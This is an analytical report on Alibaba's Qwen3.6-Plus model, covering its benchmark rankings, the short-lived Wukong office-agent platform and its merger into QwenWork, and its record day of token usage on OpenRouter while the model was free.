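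Qwen3.6-Plus ranks 27th of 93 models in Vals AI's table. It is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 (83.9%) and a point ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, which Alibaba compares it with on coding. It trails GPT-5.2 (86.7%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (88.2%), both already available when Alibaba released it. Alibaba's documentation describes the model's performance as "on par with the current state-of-the-art models", which slightly overstates its result on this test.

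The table can't show how much the model improved on Qwen3.5-Plus, because something almost certainly went wrong in the older model's run. Vals AI lists its score as 22.8%, which is worse than random guessing with four options, while the cheaper Qwen3.5 Flash scored 81.9%.

MMMU-Pro no longer separates the best models well. Vals AI stopped running it on new releases after the top score passed 90%, and Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, at 89%.

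### Design Arena and the look of the pages

MMMU-Pro tests whether a model understands an image, but not whether it can produce a good-looking page, which Design Arena asks people to judge. The start-up investor Y Combinator lists Design Arena as a project of Arcada Labs and describes it as the first crowdsourced benchmark for AI-generated design.

A user enters a request, and four randomly chosen models each produce a design. The user sees two designs at a time, without the models' names, and picks the better one. The first two votes cover all four designs. The user then compares the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other, and a fifth vote breaks the tie between the two designs that have one win each.

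Design Arena's *Methodology* turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, s. The chance that model A beats model B is s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]. An algorithm adjusts the strengths again and again until they fit the recorded wins and losses, so beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. The rating is 400 × log₁₀(s). Only the gap between two ratings matters for predicting a vote:

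| Opponent's rating minus Qwen3.6-Plus's | Votes Qwen3.6-Plus should win |
|---|---|
| −100 | 64% |
| −50 | 57% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +50 | 43% |
| +100 | 36% |

OpenRouter lists Qwen3.6-Plus with ratings of 1233 for websites, 1223 for data visualisation and 1220 for UI components such as menus and forms. It scores 1200 for games, 1183 for 3D scenes and 1152 for SVG, a format for drawings written as code. Its lowest rating is 1096, for pictures made of typed characters.

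These ratings don't show that the model is better at websites than at 3D scenes, which Alibaba singled out as a strength, because a rating depends on the opponents in its category, and every model could have different strengths. Small gaps within a category also mean little. Design Arena treats a model's results as preliminary until it has about 200 comparisons. With 200 votes between two equally good models, chance alone could move the gap by nearly 50 points in either direction.

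Code Arena, a similar voting site for coding, is a better guide to how the model compared with its rivals at release. In April 2026 Arena, which runs the site, ranked Qwen3.6-Plus seventh with a score of 1476, and Alibaba third among AI laboratories. The model scored 16 points higher than its preview version, enough to win about 52% of votes between the two. It ranked much lower, 36th, on Arena's general text ranking.

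The model's third rating, 1501.7, comes from Alibaba's own QwenWebBench. According to Alibaba Cloud, the test covers seven categories in English and Chinese, including games, animation and 3D. Software renders each page, and an AI model judges the code and the appearance. The three ratings come from different sets of models and different judges, so 1501.7 can't be compared directly with 1476 or 1233.

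Design Arena's votes are also weak evidence for visual coding. Users don't have to supply a screenshot or sketch, and voters pick the design they prefer instead of checking it against an original. A model could do well by making attractive pages from written requests but copy a client's design badly.

### Claims without an outside test

Alibaba claims in its release materials that Qwen3.6-Plus can reproduce a screenshot or wireframe, follow a long video and operate a computer by looking at the screen. None of the outside scores that OpenRouter lists measures how well it does any of these.

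Alibaba Cloud also calls the model "a reliable solution" for two business uses, retail intelligence and automated inspections, but gives no error rates for either. It doesn't define retail intelligence, which could include checking photographs of shelves for missing products or wrong prices. Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, describes the model's vision in *Qwen3.6 Flash vs Qwen3.6 Plus* as more limited than that of Qwen-VL, Alibaba's specialised line of vision models.

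General image scores are a weak guide to how well a model would inspect parts, because faults are rare. If one part in 1,000 is defective and the model wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real defect, even if it caught every defect. A factory would need to measure both false alarms and missed defects on its own parts, under its own lighting, before letting the model reject anything.

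## Wukong, the enterprise agent platform that Qwen3.6-Plus was built into

Wukong, a platform on which AI agents carried out office work for companies, was the first of Alibaba's own products to offer Qwen3.6-Plus. An employee typed a request in ordinary language, and the agents edited documents, updated spreadsheets, filled in approval forms or wrote up meetings. Wukong lasted less than five months as a separate product before Alibaba replaced it in August 2026 with QwenWork, which runs on later models.

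Alibaba launched Wukong on 17 March, the day after it announced Alibaba Token Hub (Alibaba, 2026). The Wukong Business Unit, part of Token Hub, ran the platform. According to Cheng's *Alibaba’s Wukong recasts DingTalk as part of AI-native work platform*, this was a new name for the unit behind DingTalk, Alibaba's app for workplace messages, documents, meetings and approvals. Employees could open Wukong as a desktop program or inside DingTalk. Caixin's *Alibaba Joins OpenClaw-Driven AI Agent Race With Wukong Platform* (2026) described the launch as part of a race among Chinese technology companies to build agents.

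DingTalk gave Wukong a very large potential market. Ehangzhou's *Alibaba unveils new AI work platform* (2026) cites the company's own figures of more than 20 million organisations and 800 million users for DingTalk, though these don't show how many people used Wukong.

### Commands instead of clicks

Many agents operate office software by looking at a screenshot, clicking a button and taking another screenshot to see what happened. Alibaba rebuilt DingTalk so that agents could call thousands of its functions with text commands. An agent can then book a meeting with one command instead of several clicks, which saves tokens and avoids clicking the wrong button. It can still pick the wrong command or fill it in incorrectly.

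Wukong could also operate a user's computer and browser. Alibaba planned to connect its other businesses over time, including the shopping site Taobao, the wholesale marketplace 1688 and the payment service Alipay. Each would become a "skill", a package that an agent can load for a particular kind of job. Alibaba also built sets of skills for one-person businesses in ten fields, such as law, recruitment and manufacturing. It said the set for cross-border online sellers could cut a week of choosing products, finding suppliers and writing listings to an afternoon, but no independent evidence supports that figure.

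### A customs form, step by step

One of the jobs that Alibaba described at the launch is a customs form. An employee is travelling when an email arrives from a client, and the company's templates are back at the office. As Cheng tells it, the job would run like this:

1. The employee asks Wukong to deal with the client's file.
2. Wukong takes control of the office computer and downloads the file.
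3. It opens a customs declaration template that the company has used before.
4. It puts the new file into that format.
5. It sends the finished document back.

Wukong can coordinate several agents, but Alibaba described this job as a single sequence of steps and did not assign them to different agents. The job could be split so that one agent fetches the file, another finds the template and a third checks the finished form against the original.

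The job involves the employee's email and the files on the office computer. If the template is in DingTalk, an administrator must already have approved Wukong's access to the company's data there. Alibaba says nobody needs to do anything more after that. This is convenient for a routine form, but Wukong could send a declaration with the wrong value or product code before anyone has read it. For one-person businesses, Alibaba described a more cautious arrangement in which the user makes the decisions and approves the results.

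Alibaba said Wukong could handle the customs form, but did not name a customer that had used Wukong for this or give an error rate.

### Permissions and records

Wukong inherits a company's existing permissions, so an agent can see whatever the employee using it can. According to DingTalk's *Privacy and security* page, the employee applies for access in Wukong's settings, and the agent can read the data once an administrator, who is notified in DingTalk, agrees. Agents work in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what they can damage, and leave records that the company can audit. Chen Hang, DingTalk's founder, said the team had also worked on keeping old versions of files and undoing changes.

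Inherited permissions stop an agent from opening the payroll for someone who isn't allowed to see it, but a payroll manager's agent could still paste salaries into the wrong message.

DingTalk acknowledges two gaps on the same help page. Users could turn on Wukong's access to their DingTalk data but could not yet turn it off, which DingTalk said it was urgently working to fix. Companies also had no way to check which employees had installed Wukong. DingTalk says that using Wukong will not leak company data, but it also advises users to follow their employer's security rules to avoid leaks. It cites more than 20 security and compliance certifications that Wukong obtained through DingTalk.

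Alibaba has described the audit records only in general terms. A company whose agent overwrote a contract would need to know what the agent had changed, when, and on whose instructions. DingTalk's help pages describe spending records in much more detail. Administrators can check and cap each employee's spending.

Alibaba nevertheless sold Wukong as a safer choice than OpenClaw. In March a Chinese cybersecurity body warned that OpenClaw's weak default settings could let attackers take over a system. Chen Hang said that DingTalk's customer service advised companies not to use OpenClaw directly in offices unless trained staff had secured it.

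### Price and access

Wukong began as an invitation-only test, free for the time being to companies that already paid for DingTalk. Çelebi (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen3.6-Plus for enterprise AI applications* that it was still invitation-only on 2 April. In its *Wukong Enterprise Membership FAQ*, DingTalk promised a full launch of company memberships that month, and members needed no invitation code.

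Customers paid in credits, which agents used up as they worked. The free allowance comes from DingTalk's *Packages and Pricing* page:

| Plan | Price per person per month | Credits per month | Classes of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | Up to 700 | Standard and premium |
| Ordinary member | 39 yuan | 1,000 | Standard, premium and flagship |
| Premium member | 99 yuan | 3,000 | The same, plus the customer's own model |

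Extra credits cost 9.8 yuan for 200. DingTalk's *Wukong Enterprise Membership Purchase Guide* also says that when a company's credits ran out, Wukong automatically switched to the employee's personal credits, including any the employee had bought. Outside China, DingTalk advertised Wukong at $20 a month, compared with $2,000 for a person doing the same work, and promised a tenfold gain in productivity. No outside measurement supports these sales claims.

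### From announcement to integration

On 2 April Alibaba Cloud said only that Qwen3.6-Plus "will be integrated" into Wukong and the Qwen App, Alibaba's consumer AI app. The Wukong integration followed almost at once. In a notice on a site that sells DingTalk services, DingTalk (2026) told subscribers they could use the model from that day in version 0.9.20 and later. The restriction to subscribers suggests that Qwen3.6-Plus was in the flagship class, though DingTalk's price list does not name individual models.

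The notice gives three examples of what the model would do in Wukong: build and test a website for a lone developer, compare clauses across a lawyer's contracts, and look up data and fill in forms for staff in finance or manufacturing. The notice reports no results for these tasks. Qwen3.6-Plus's benchmark scores are little help in judging how well it would do them, because the scores come from other harnesses and mostly from other kinds of work.

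DingTalk also promoted the model's low token price on Alibaba's API, although Wukong's customers paid in credits. At the API's Beijing rates, the ten-step repair job with 254,000 prompt tokens would cost about 0.53 yuan, so 39 yuan would cover 73 such jobs. The number an ordinary membership covered depends on how many tokens a credit bought, which DingTalk's help pages don't specify. DingTalk advises companies to record their use for one or two weeks and budget from that.

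There is less evidence for the Qwen App because the April announcement gave no date or version number for it. By November the app offered help in more than 20 areas, including shopping, travel and study, according to *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026), a report on Alibaba's quarterly results.

### Complaints from Alibaba's own staff

By June, Wukong was losing ground inside Alibaba to QoderWork, a desktop agent from another team. In *谁来给阿里Agent扛旗？*, 李 (2026) collected complaints from employees. Wukong sometimes failed to tell whether to add text to a DingTalk document or replace what was there. In some edits, images disappeared or content turned into a "loading" message. One employee asked it to post in a group chat and tag a colleague, but it typed the name as plain text, so the colleague got no alert.

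The accounts are anonymous, and there is no way to tell how common the faults were or which model was running. But the failed tag shows a limit of replacing clicks with commands. Typing a name after an @ sign and tagging a person look the same on screen but are different operations in the software, and the agent has to choose the right one. The ability to undo changes, which Chen Hang had stressed in March, would help with an overwritten document only if someone noticed the damage.

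One employee told Li that they now used QoderWork almost exclusively. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told the QoderWork team that their product had the most daily users, weekly users and token use of any AI tool in the group.

Outside figures were no better for Wukong. 苗 (2026), in *独家丨阿里两个秘密小组与悟空重组，目标并不是WorkBuddy*, gives estimates by third-party analysts of desktop visits to office agents in June:

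| Product | Company | Visits in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | Tencent | 20.97 million |
| TRAE IDE (Chinese version) | ByteDance | 12.79 million |
| QoderWork | Alibaba | 7.88 million |
| Wukong | Alibaba | 1.31 million |

Wukong had about 2% of the market on this measure, with fewer than one visit for every 15 organisations on DingTalk. The estimates may leave out some use inside DingTalk, and a visit could involve a single question or a day's work. Even so, three months after its launch, Wukong was getting little use relative to DingTalk's reach.

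### The merger into QwenWork

Chen Hang left in June after a debate over AI strategy, and Chen Yusen took over, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba’s DingTalk chief departs after debate erupts over AI strategy* (2026). On 2 July Alibaba confirmed that it was combining Wukong with QoderWork and MuleRun, an agent product that Chen Yusen had led. 智东西's *突发！阿里AI产线大整合，92年陈宇森统管三大Agent* (2026) attributed the decision to overlap between the three products and pressure from Tencent and ByteDance. Alibaba assured customers that it would upgrade their services seamlessly and preserve all their rights.

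The result, QwenWork, opened for public testing on 3 August and did not use Wukong as its base. 智东西 had reported that Alibaba would build it on QoderWork, while 苗 described it as a new product that drew on the technology of all three.

QwenWork delivered some of the connections that Alibaba had promised for Wukong. By 18 August it worked with DingTalk, ByteDance's Feishu, Tencent's WeCom and Slack, according to 东方财富网's *阿里盘中涨近5%！“千问办公”接入企业微信 实现国内三大办公平台全面支持* (2026). That day, WeCom began letting agents of all kinds, including Tencent's own WorkBuddy, use its functions through text commands. Direct access to an office app had set Wukong apart in March, but it was becoming common. An international version of QwenWork followed later in August, according to 香港商報's *阿里「千問辦公」國際版QwenWork開啟公測* (2026).

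Alibaba built its newer Qwen3.8 model into QwenWork on the day testing began, so Qwen3.6-Plus can have been the platform's leading model for four months at most. 象先志 (2026), in *Qwen3.8，是千问办公的“塞尔达”吗？*, found that QwenWork's menu named only one model, Qwen3.8-Max. The other options were levels of quality and price that didn't specify a model and could include models from other companies. Alibaba added Qwen3.8-Flash later in August, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s QwenWork adds Qwen3.8-Flash with a new Standard mode* (2026). Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November, but 陈 (2026), in *豆包工作上线“工作台”功能；阿里巴巴发布全新一代基座大模型Qwen4-Max*, mentions only Alibaba's AI platform for developers, its API and a token subscription as ways to use it. The Qwen3.8 models are therefore the latest with clear evidence of use in QwenWork.

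QwenWork still performed unevenly. In a late July test that 象先志 describes, QwenWork made an accurate 12-page presentation on Alphabet's quarterly results in about seven minutes, but took 68 minutes to build a shopping website. When the tester asked it to turn an article into a Feishu document, the text came out garbled and it never delivered a usable file.

### Why Alibaba wanted an office platform

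Developers on OpenRouter can easily switch models, but a company that adopts an office platform buys a seat for each employee, approves access to its data and builds up templates and skills that would be hard to move. The company's agents may then use tokens every working day. Alibaba can also replace the platform's model, as it did in August, without requiring the customer to switch platforms.

苗 reports that Alibaba's leaders chose to focus on businesses because DingTalk and Alibaba Cloud already had relationships with about a million of them. In the short term, they would judge QwenWork mainly on how well it worked and met companies' needs, and less on its number of users. QwenWork cost more than Wukong. *阿里千问办公开启公测，整合三大Agent产品瞄准企业级市场* (钟, 2026) lists prices of 78 and 158 yuan a month for individuals and 198 yuan per seat for companies.

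In November Alibaba said that companies in many industries had widely adopted QwenWork, but it gave no customer count. It said that Accio, its AI tool for global trade, had 100,000 paying businesses.

The Alibaba segment that contains its model laboratories, the Qwen App and QwenWork is not yet profitable, despite steady use. Its revenue rose 51% from a year earlier to 4.4 billion yuan in the September quarter, which Alibaba credited to demand for agents, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Its adjusted loss roughly tripled from a year earlier to 10.5 billion yuan, which Alibaba blamed on investment in AI and the cost of running models for the Qwen App. These totals don't separate out QwenWork, so they don't show whether the price of a company seat, 198 yuan a month, covers the cost of the tokens its agents use.

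## The record day: 1.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter

Qwen3.6-Plus caught on much faster on OpenRouter than Wukong did in offices. It led the platform's daily ranking within two days of its release, while it was free to use there.

### From the preview to the record

The model first appeared on OpenRouter on Monday 30 March, as a free preview. OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Plus Preview (free)* (2026) showed an early count of about 9 billion tokens. Alibaba released the finished model on the morning of Thursday 2 April, and it went live on OpenRouter that evening, China time. These times come from *阿里千问3.6Plus大模型登顶全球模型调用排行榜首* (2026), a report by the state news agency China News Service that the financial site Eastmoney republished.

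The weekly totals in the table below come from The Manila Times's *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026). The number of days at the top comes from Zhitong Finance's *Alibaba-W rose over 7% in the afternoon* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monday 30 March | OpenRouter lists the free preview |
| Thursday 2 April | Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Plus, and a free variant goes live on OpenRouter |
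| Saturday 4 April | The model tops the daily ranking with more than 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Sunday 5 April | The week ends with 4.6 trillion tokens for the free variant and 1.64 trillion for the preview |
| Tuesday 7 April | The model leads OpenRouter's new weekly ranking, after four days in a row at the top of the daily one |

### Who called it a record

OpenRouter announced the record on social media, and China News Service included a screenshot of the announcement in its report. According to the caption, OpenRouter wrote that Qwen3.6-Plus had broken the record and called it the strongest performance by a new model.

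Later reports add little independent support for the figure, because the many articles about the record all depend on OpenRouter's own count. The article in The Manila Times largely repeats one that the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, published under almost the same title on 7 April, and both cite OpenRouter's data and other media reports. This is no reason to doubt the figure, since only OpenRouter can count its own traffic.

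According to Zhitong Finance, no model on OpenRouter had processed more than 1 trillion tokens in a day before. Qwen3.6-Plus's 1.4 trillion therefore beat the previous record by at least 40%.

The previous holder may have been MiMo-V2-Pro, a model from the phone maker Xiaomi. It led the weekly ranking about two weeks earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*. The top nine models that week were five Chinese ones, with 7.36 trillion tokens between them, and four American ones, with 3.54 trillion. The leading American model came fifth and must have had at least a quarter of the American total, or 0.88 trillion. The three Chinese models between it and MiMo-V2-Pro each had at least that much too. From these totals, MiMo-V2-Pro had at most 4.7 trillion tokens that week, an average of 0.67 trillion a day, though its best day could have been higher.

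China News Service called the result a global record, but the count covers only OpenRouter. It also described the ranking as measuring the tokens that developers and companies pay for, but the variant that set this record was free.

Alibaba's shares rose more than 7% on the afternoon of 8 April. Zhitong Finance linked the rise to the ranking but also mentioned new government guidance encouraging online retailers to use AI, so the ranking may have contributed little.

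### Which day OpenRouter counted

The record appeared on Saturday 4 April, but the tokens were probably from Friday 3 April. OpenRouter's daily ranking covers the latest complete day in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is eight hours behind Beijing. The UTC day of 3 April ended at 8 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing, and the next one ended on Sunday morning, too late for a report dated 4 April.

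Thursday 2 April is unlikely to be the record day because the free variant went live that evening in China. If evening means 6 p.m. or later, at most 14 hours of the UTC day remained. The model's four days at the top also fit a start on 3 April, since the latest complete day on 7 April was 6 April.

The main uncertainty is whether OpenRouter changed its method after describing it in September. If the daily ranking in April covered the previous 24 hours instead of a complete UTC day, the record could include part of Saturday.

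China News Service reported that usage jumped by 711% but did not give the starting point. If the comparison was with the day before, the free variant processed about 0.17 trillion tokens on 2 April, since 1.4 trillion is 8.11 times that. Subtracting both days from the weekly total of 4.6 trillion would leave about 3 trillion for the weekend.

In the weekly ranking shown on 8 April, the free variant's total had risen by about 1.7 trillion tokens, to 6.27 trillion. The seven-day window had dropped 30 and 31 March, when this variant didn't yet exist, and had presumably added 6 and 7 April, which would then account for the whole increase.

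| UTC day | Free variant's tokens | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April (part of the day) | about 0.17 trillion | – |
| 3 April | more than 1.4 trillion | more than 1.4 trillion |
| 4 and 5 April | about 3 trillion | about 1.5 trillion |
| 6 and 7 April | about 1.7 trillion | about 0.8 trillion |

By these estimates, Qwen3.6-Plus may have beaten its own record over the weekend. The 711% figure is the weakest part of the calculation, but the result doesn't depend on it much. Even if the model had run at its record pace for all 14 hours on 2 April, the weekend would still have averaged about 1.2 trillion tokens a day. Heavy use therefore lasted at least three days before it dropped.

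A short burst like this is hard to compare with steadier use. In their study of OpenRouter, Aubakirova and colleagues mostly totaled tokens by week, partly to keep brief spikes from distorting the results. Qwen3.6-Plus also ranked first by weekly tokens.

### What the tokens were

OpenRouter's early count for the free variant splits about 38 billion tokens by type. This is less than 3% of the record day's total, but the preview's early count has almost the same split:

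| Type of token | Preview | Free variant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 8.88 billion (98.3%) | 37.6 billion (98.4%) |
| Reasoning | 84.3 million (0.9%) | 359 million (0.9%) |
| Completion | 70.3 million (0.8%) | 240 million (0.6%) |

The preview and the finished model went live three days apart, so the similar results make it more likely that the record day was similar too. If it was, Qwen3.6-Plus wrote only about 22 billion of the 1.4 trillion tokens, and users and their software sent the rest.

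Coding agents produce lopsided ratios like this because they resend earlier text at every step and get short replies. Suppose an agent starts with C tokens of context, adds g tokens per step and writes o tokens each time. Over n steps, the ratio of input to output is

[C + g(n − 1)/2] / o.

In the test-repair example, C was 20,000, g was 1,200 and o was 200. The ratio of input to output tokens is 100 to one after one step, 127 to one after ten and 157 to one after twenty. By contrast, a chat user who types a 300-token question and gets a 500-token answer uses more output than input.

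OpenRouter's traffic was already shifting toward agent-style use before Qwen3.6-Plus. Aubakirova and colleagues called such use the platform's fastest-growing behaviour in the article that introduced their study. Prompts were getting longer, and sessions had more turns.

Qwen3.6-Plus's early ratio of input to output tokens was 63 to one. That is between the platform's late-2025 average of roughly 15 to one and the ratio of about 560 to one for a typical step in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged. A mixture of these two kinds of traffic could produce the observed ratio if coding agents like those accounted for about 77% of the tokens.

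This is only an illustration, because other kinds of use can produce the same ratio. A single request to summarise a 25,000-token report in 400 tokens has a ratio of 63 to one, with no agent involved. China News Service reported that developers were connecting the model to OpenClaw and asking it to make websites, games and small apps, which supports the idea that agents were a large part of the traffic but doesn't establish their share.

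The number of requests behind the record is even less certain, because it depends on how long each one was. The table below uses three sizes: the average prompt on OpenRouter in late 2025, a typical longer request about code, and a median step in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged. The last column gives the minimum number of users needed to send that many requests if each used all 1,000 free requests a day that OpenRouter allows customers who have bought credits.

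| Average tokens per request | Requests in 1.4 trillion tokens | Smallest possible number of users |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 233 million | 233,000 |
| 20,000 | 70 million | 70,000 |
| 120,000 | 12 million | 12,000 |

The real number of users was almost certainly higher, since few people would reach the limit. The calculation also assumes that the same limit applied in April. But it shows that about 12,000 of the platform's millions of developers could have set the record if their prompts were long enough.

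### What the tokens would have cost

The split between input and output makes it possible to estimate what the record day would have cost at the paid version's prices. If 98.4% of the 1.4 trillion tokens were input, the calculation at OpenRouter's list price is:

1. Input: 1.378 trillion tokens at $0.325 per million cost about $448,000.
2. Output: 22 billion tokens at $1.95 per million cost about $43,000.
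3. The total is about $491,000.

Caching can lower the bill, since OpenRouter charges $0.0325 per million tokens for text it reads from the cache. At the later effective input price of $0.175, the same day's usage would have cost about $284,000.

The effective price depends on how customers use the model. In another OpenRouter snapshot, it was $0.403 per million tokens, above the list price. Storing text in the cache costs $0.406 per million tokens, so customers who store prompts and seldom reuse them can pay more than they would without caching. Cache storage alone can't explain an average of $0.403, because some of the input presumably came from the cache at the lower rate. Alibaba's higher prices for very long requests might account for the rest.

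| Prices used | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cost of the record day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter's list price | $0.325 | $1.95 | $491,000 |
| OpenRouter's effective price, lower snapshot | $0.175 | $1.95 | $284,000 |
| OpenRouter's effective price, higher snapshot | $0.403 | $1.95 | $598,000 |
| Alibaba's own API | $0.50 | $3.00 | $755,000 |

All four totals are illustrations, because users of the free variant paid nothing, and many would have sent fewer tokens or used another model if they had been charged. The totals also aren't estimates of Alibaba's costs, because a price can be above or below what it costs to run a model.

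At list price, input tokens would have made up 91% of the bill, even though each output token costs six times as much. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025), a study of agents that use outside tools, reports that output tokens usually cost four to eight times as much as input tokens.

The dollar value of a record also depends on the mix of input and output tokens. At the platform's late-2025 ratio of 15 input tokens to one output token, 1.4 trillion tokens would have cost about $597,000 at list price, over $100,000 more than at the ratio in the early count. The cost would have been $455,000 if all the tokens were input and $2.73 million if all were output.

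OpenRouter's own share would have been small. Its standard fee of 5.5% on $491,000 comes to about $27,000.

### How large the record was

OpenRouter processed 27 trillion tokens in the week from 30 March to 5 April, according to media calculations cited by The Manila Times. The free variant of Qwen3.6-Plus accounted for 17% of this and the preview for another 6%, although the finished version was available for only about three and a half days that week.

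Some of that traffic probably came from users switching from other models. The platform's total rose by 18.9% from the week before, or about 4.3 trillion tokens. The two Qwen variants, neither of which existed the previous week, added 6.24 trillion, so use of all other models combined must have fallen by about 1.9 trillion tokens, or 9%. If that whole drop came from users switching to Qwen, switching would explain a little under a third of Qwen's traffic, and the rest would be additional use. But Easter fell on 5 April, and the long weekend may also have reduced the use of other models.

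The figure of 27 trillion tokens covers only OpenRouter, though The Manila Times describes it as global usage of AI models. It can't be a world total, because the same article reports that China alone averaged 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to China's National Data Administration.

| Comparison | Tokens per day | Record day as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, 30 March to 5 April | 3.9 trillion | 36% |
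| OpenAI's API, October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | 16% |
| China, March 2026 | 140 trillion | 1% |

These comparisons favor Qwen3.6-Plus somewhat, because they set one of its best days against averages for everyone else. The OpenAI figure was also about six months old by April, and traffic had probably grown since then. It covers all the models on OpenAI's API, so it doesn't show whether any one of them processed more than 1.4 trillion tokens in a day. A single model handling a sixth of that traffic would have passed Qwen's record on an average day.

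The record partly reflected OpenRouter's own growth. In late November 2025 the whole platform processed a little over 1 trillion tokens a day, less than Qwen3.6-Plus alone processed on its record day four months later. The record was still small compared with China's reported use of 140 trillion tokens a day, or 1.4 trillion about every 14 minutes.

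## The free offer behind the record, and usage after it ended

The free offer behind the record lasted about two weeks at most, and Qwen3.6-Plus dropped out of OpenRouter's top nine almost as soon as the offer ended.

### The terms

On 30 March OpenRouter listed the preview at $0 for input and output, with the full context window of 1 million tokens. The free variant of the finished model had the same price and window. The main restriction was OpenRouter's daily cap on free requests. If the current limits already applied in April, users who had bought credits could make 1,000 free requests a day.

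Users also gave up some privacy. According to a notice on the preview's page, the model collected prompts and completions, which could be used to improve it. The finished model's page had no such notice when OpenRouter had counted only about 38 billion tokens, but OpenRouter had added it by 6 April. Some developers may therefore have sent their code on the record day without knowing that it could be collected.

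### What each side gained

Users got a strong coding model for free. At the paid version's list price, 1,000 requests a day averaging 20,000 tokens each would have cost about $7 a day. At 120,000 tokens each, about the size of a typical step in a long coding session, the same number of requests would have cost about $42.

Alibaba got publicity, a large-scale test and data. Coding sessions are particularly useful for training because they often include evidence of whether the model succeeded. A session can contain the developer's request, the model's edits and the results of the project's tests. The notice allowed Alibaba to train on this data, but it doesn't show that Alibaba did so.

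Much of the text in the data was also repeated, because agents resend the same files at every step. In the ten-step repair job, only about an eighth of the tokens were distinct text.

OpenRouter gained traffic, and the higher request limit gave users a reason to buy credits.

### The risk of sending private code

Suppose a developer asks an agent why a billing program can't connect to its database. The agent opens a configuration file that contains the database password, then reads an error log with customers' names in it. The password, the names and the billing code are now in the data the notice covers.

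The developer can change the password but can't take back the code. A model trained on the code could occasionally reproduce parts of it for someone else. The notice doesn't say how long the data would be kept or how a user could have it deleted. An employee might also break a contract just by sending an employer's code, even if nobody misused it.

Paying was a cheap way to reduce this risk. The paid version's page had no such notice in late April, and the ten-step repair job would have cost less than ten cents on that version. A company would still need to check the provider's terms, because the lack of a notice doesn't guarantee privacy.

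### When the free offer ended

The free variant probably closed between 8 and 14 April. It was still first in the weekly ranking that OpenRouter showed on 8 April. Digital Applied's *Free AI Models You Can Use Right Now* (2026), a guide from a marketing services company, still called the model free on 12 April. But it gave the model's weekly total as 1.64 trillion tokens, which was the preview's figure for the week to 5 April, so its information may have been out of date.

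The rankings for 13–19 April help date the end of the free offer. According to Coinlive, four Chinese models were in that week's top nine, none of them from Qwen. The lowest of the four, MiniMax M2.7, came seventh with 0.961 trillion tokens, so Qwen3.6-Plus must have had fewer. At its estimated pace of 0.8 trillion a day on 6 and 7 April, the free variant would have passed that total in little more than a day. It must therefore have closed by about 14 April, unless its traffic had already fallen sharply.

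Traffic had dropped before then. Coinlive's percentage changes imply that the Chinese models in the top nine together processed about 5.83 trillion tokens on 6–12 April. M2.7 accounted for about 1.19 trillion of this, which leaves at most 4.64 trillion for Qwen, compared with 5.6 trillion for a full week at 0.8 trillion a day.

Alibaba ended another free way to use the model at about the same time. Qwen Code, its coding agent, had let anyone with a Qwen account send up to 1,000 requests a day. ai-suka's *Qwen Code Free Tier Discontinued* says that Alibaba cut this to 100 on 13 April and closed the free tier two days later. An AI agent wrote that post, so its dates are less certain than OpenRouter's, though it links to the changes on GitHub. The free tier had lasted eight months. Its users could switch to Alibaba's $50-a-month coding plan, pay through OpenRouter or the hosting company Fireworks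 AI, or use their own API key.

Requests on that tier went straight to Alibaba, so losing them did not reduce OpenRouter's totals. But the timing suggests Alibaba was cutting back free use of Qwen3.6-Plus more widely, perhaps because of the cost.

### Usage of the paid version

Very few of the tokens stayed once the model had a price. OpenRouter's *Qwen* (2026), the page for the paid version, gave this daily count on 28 April:

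| Type of token | Paid version, 28 April | Free variant, early count |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.99 billion | 37.6 billion |
| Reasoning | 69.9 million | 359 million |
| Completion | 18.5 million | 240 million |
| Input tokens per output token | 23 | 63 |

The paid version's total is about 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.15% of the record day's total. At list price, those tokens would have cost about $820, and the record day's would have cost about $491,000. The paid version's lower ratio of input to output suggests that agents with very long contexts made up less of the traffic.

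The figure of 2.1 billion tokens a day is unconfirmed and may cover only part of a day. On 12 May OpenRouter ranked the paid version 31st for the week but showed no daily count. That rank makes the figure look too low. At 2.1 billion a day, the weekly total would be about 15 billion, or 0.13% of the roughly 11 trillion shared by all the models outside the top nine in mid-April. A model in 31st place would normally have a larger share.

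The rank also limits how much usage Qwen3.6-Plus can have had. If 30 models had more tokens, it can't have had more than a thirty-first of the platform's total. *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑* (宋, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's weekly total rose every week from late April to 21 June, when it reached 46.7 trillion. A thirty-first of that is 1.5 trillion a week, or 0.22 trillion a day. May's total was lower, so the paid version was then running at less than a sixth of its record pace, and probably far less.

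The price was low compared with American models but not with other Chinese ones. MiniMax-M2.5, which was cheaper and had slightly outscored Qwen3.6-Plus on SWE-bench, processed 1.05 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 13–19 April. Some Qwen users may have moved to Alibaba's own API, though it cost more.

### The break in the Chinese lead

Chinese models had been ahead of American ones on OpenRouter for three weeks by 22 March, as Yicai Global reported at the time, and for five weeks by 5 April. Yicai Global later counted 30 straight weeks to 22 November, which puts the start of that run in the week ending 3 May, so the first run had ended before then.

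The totals below cover only the top-ranked models. Those for 6–12 April are calculated from Coinlive's percentage changes.

| Week | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| 16–22 March | 7.36 trillion | 3.54 trillion |
| 6–12 April | about 5.83 trillion | about 4.07 trillion |
| 13–19 April | 4.44 trillion | 4.91 trillion |
| 15–21 June | 18.81 trillion | 5.76 trillion |

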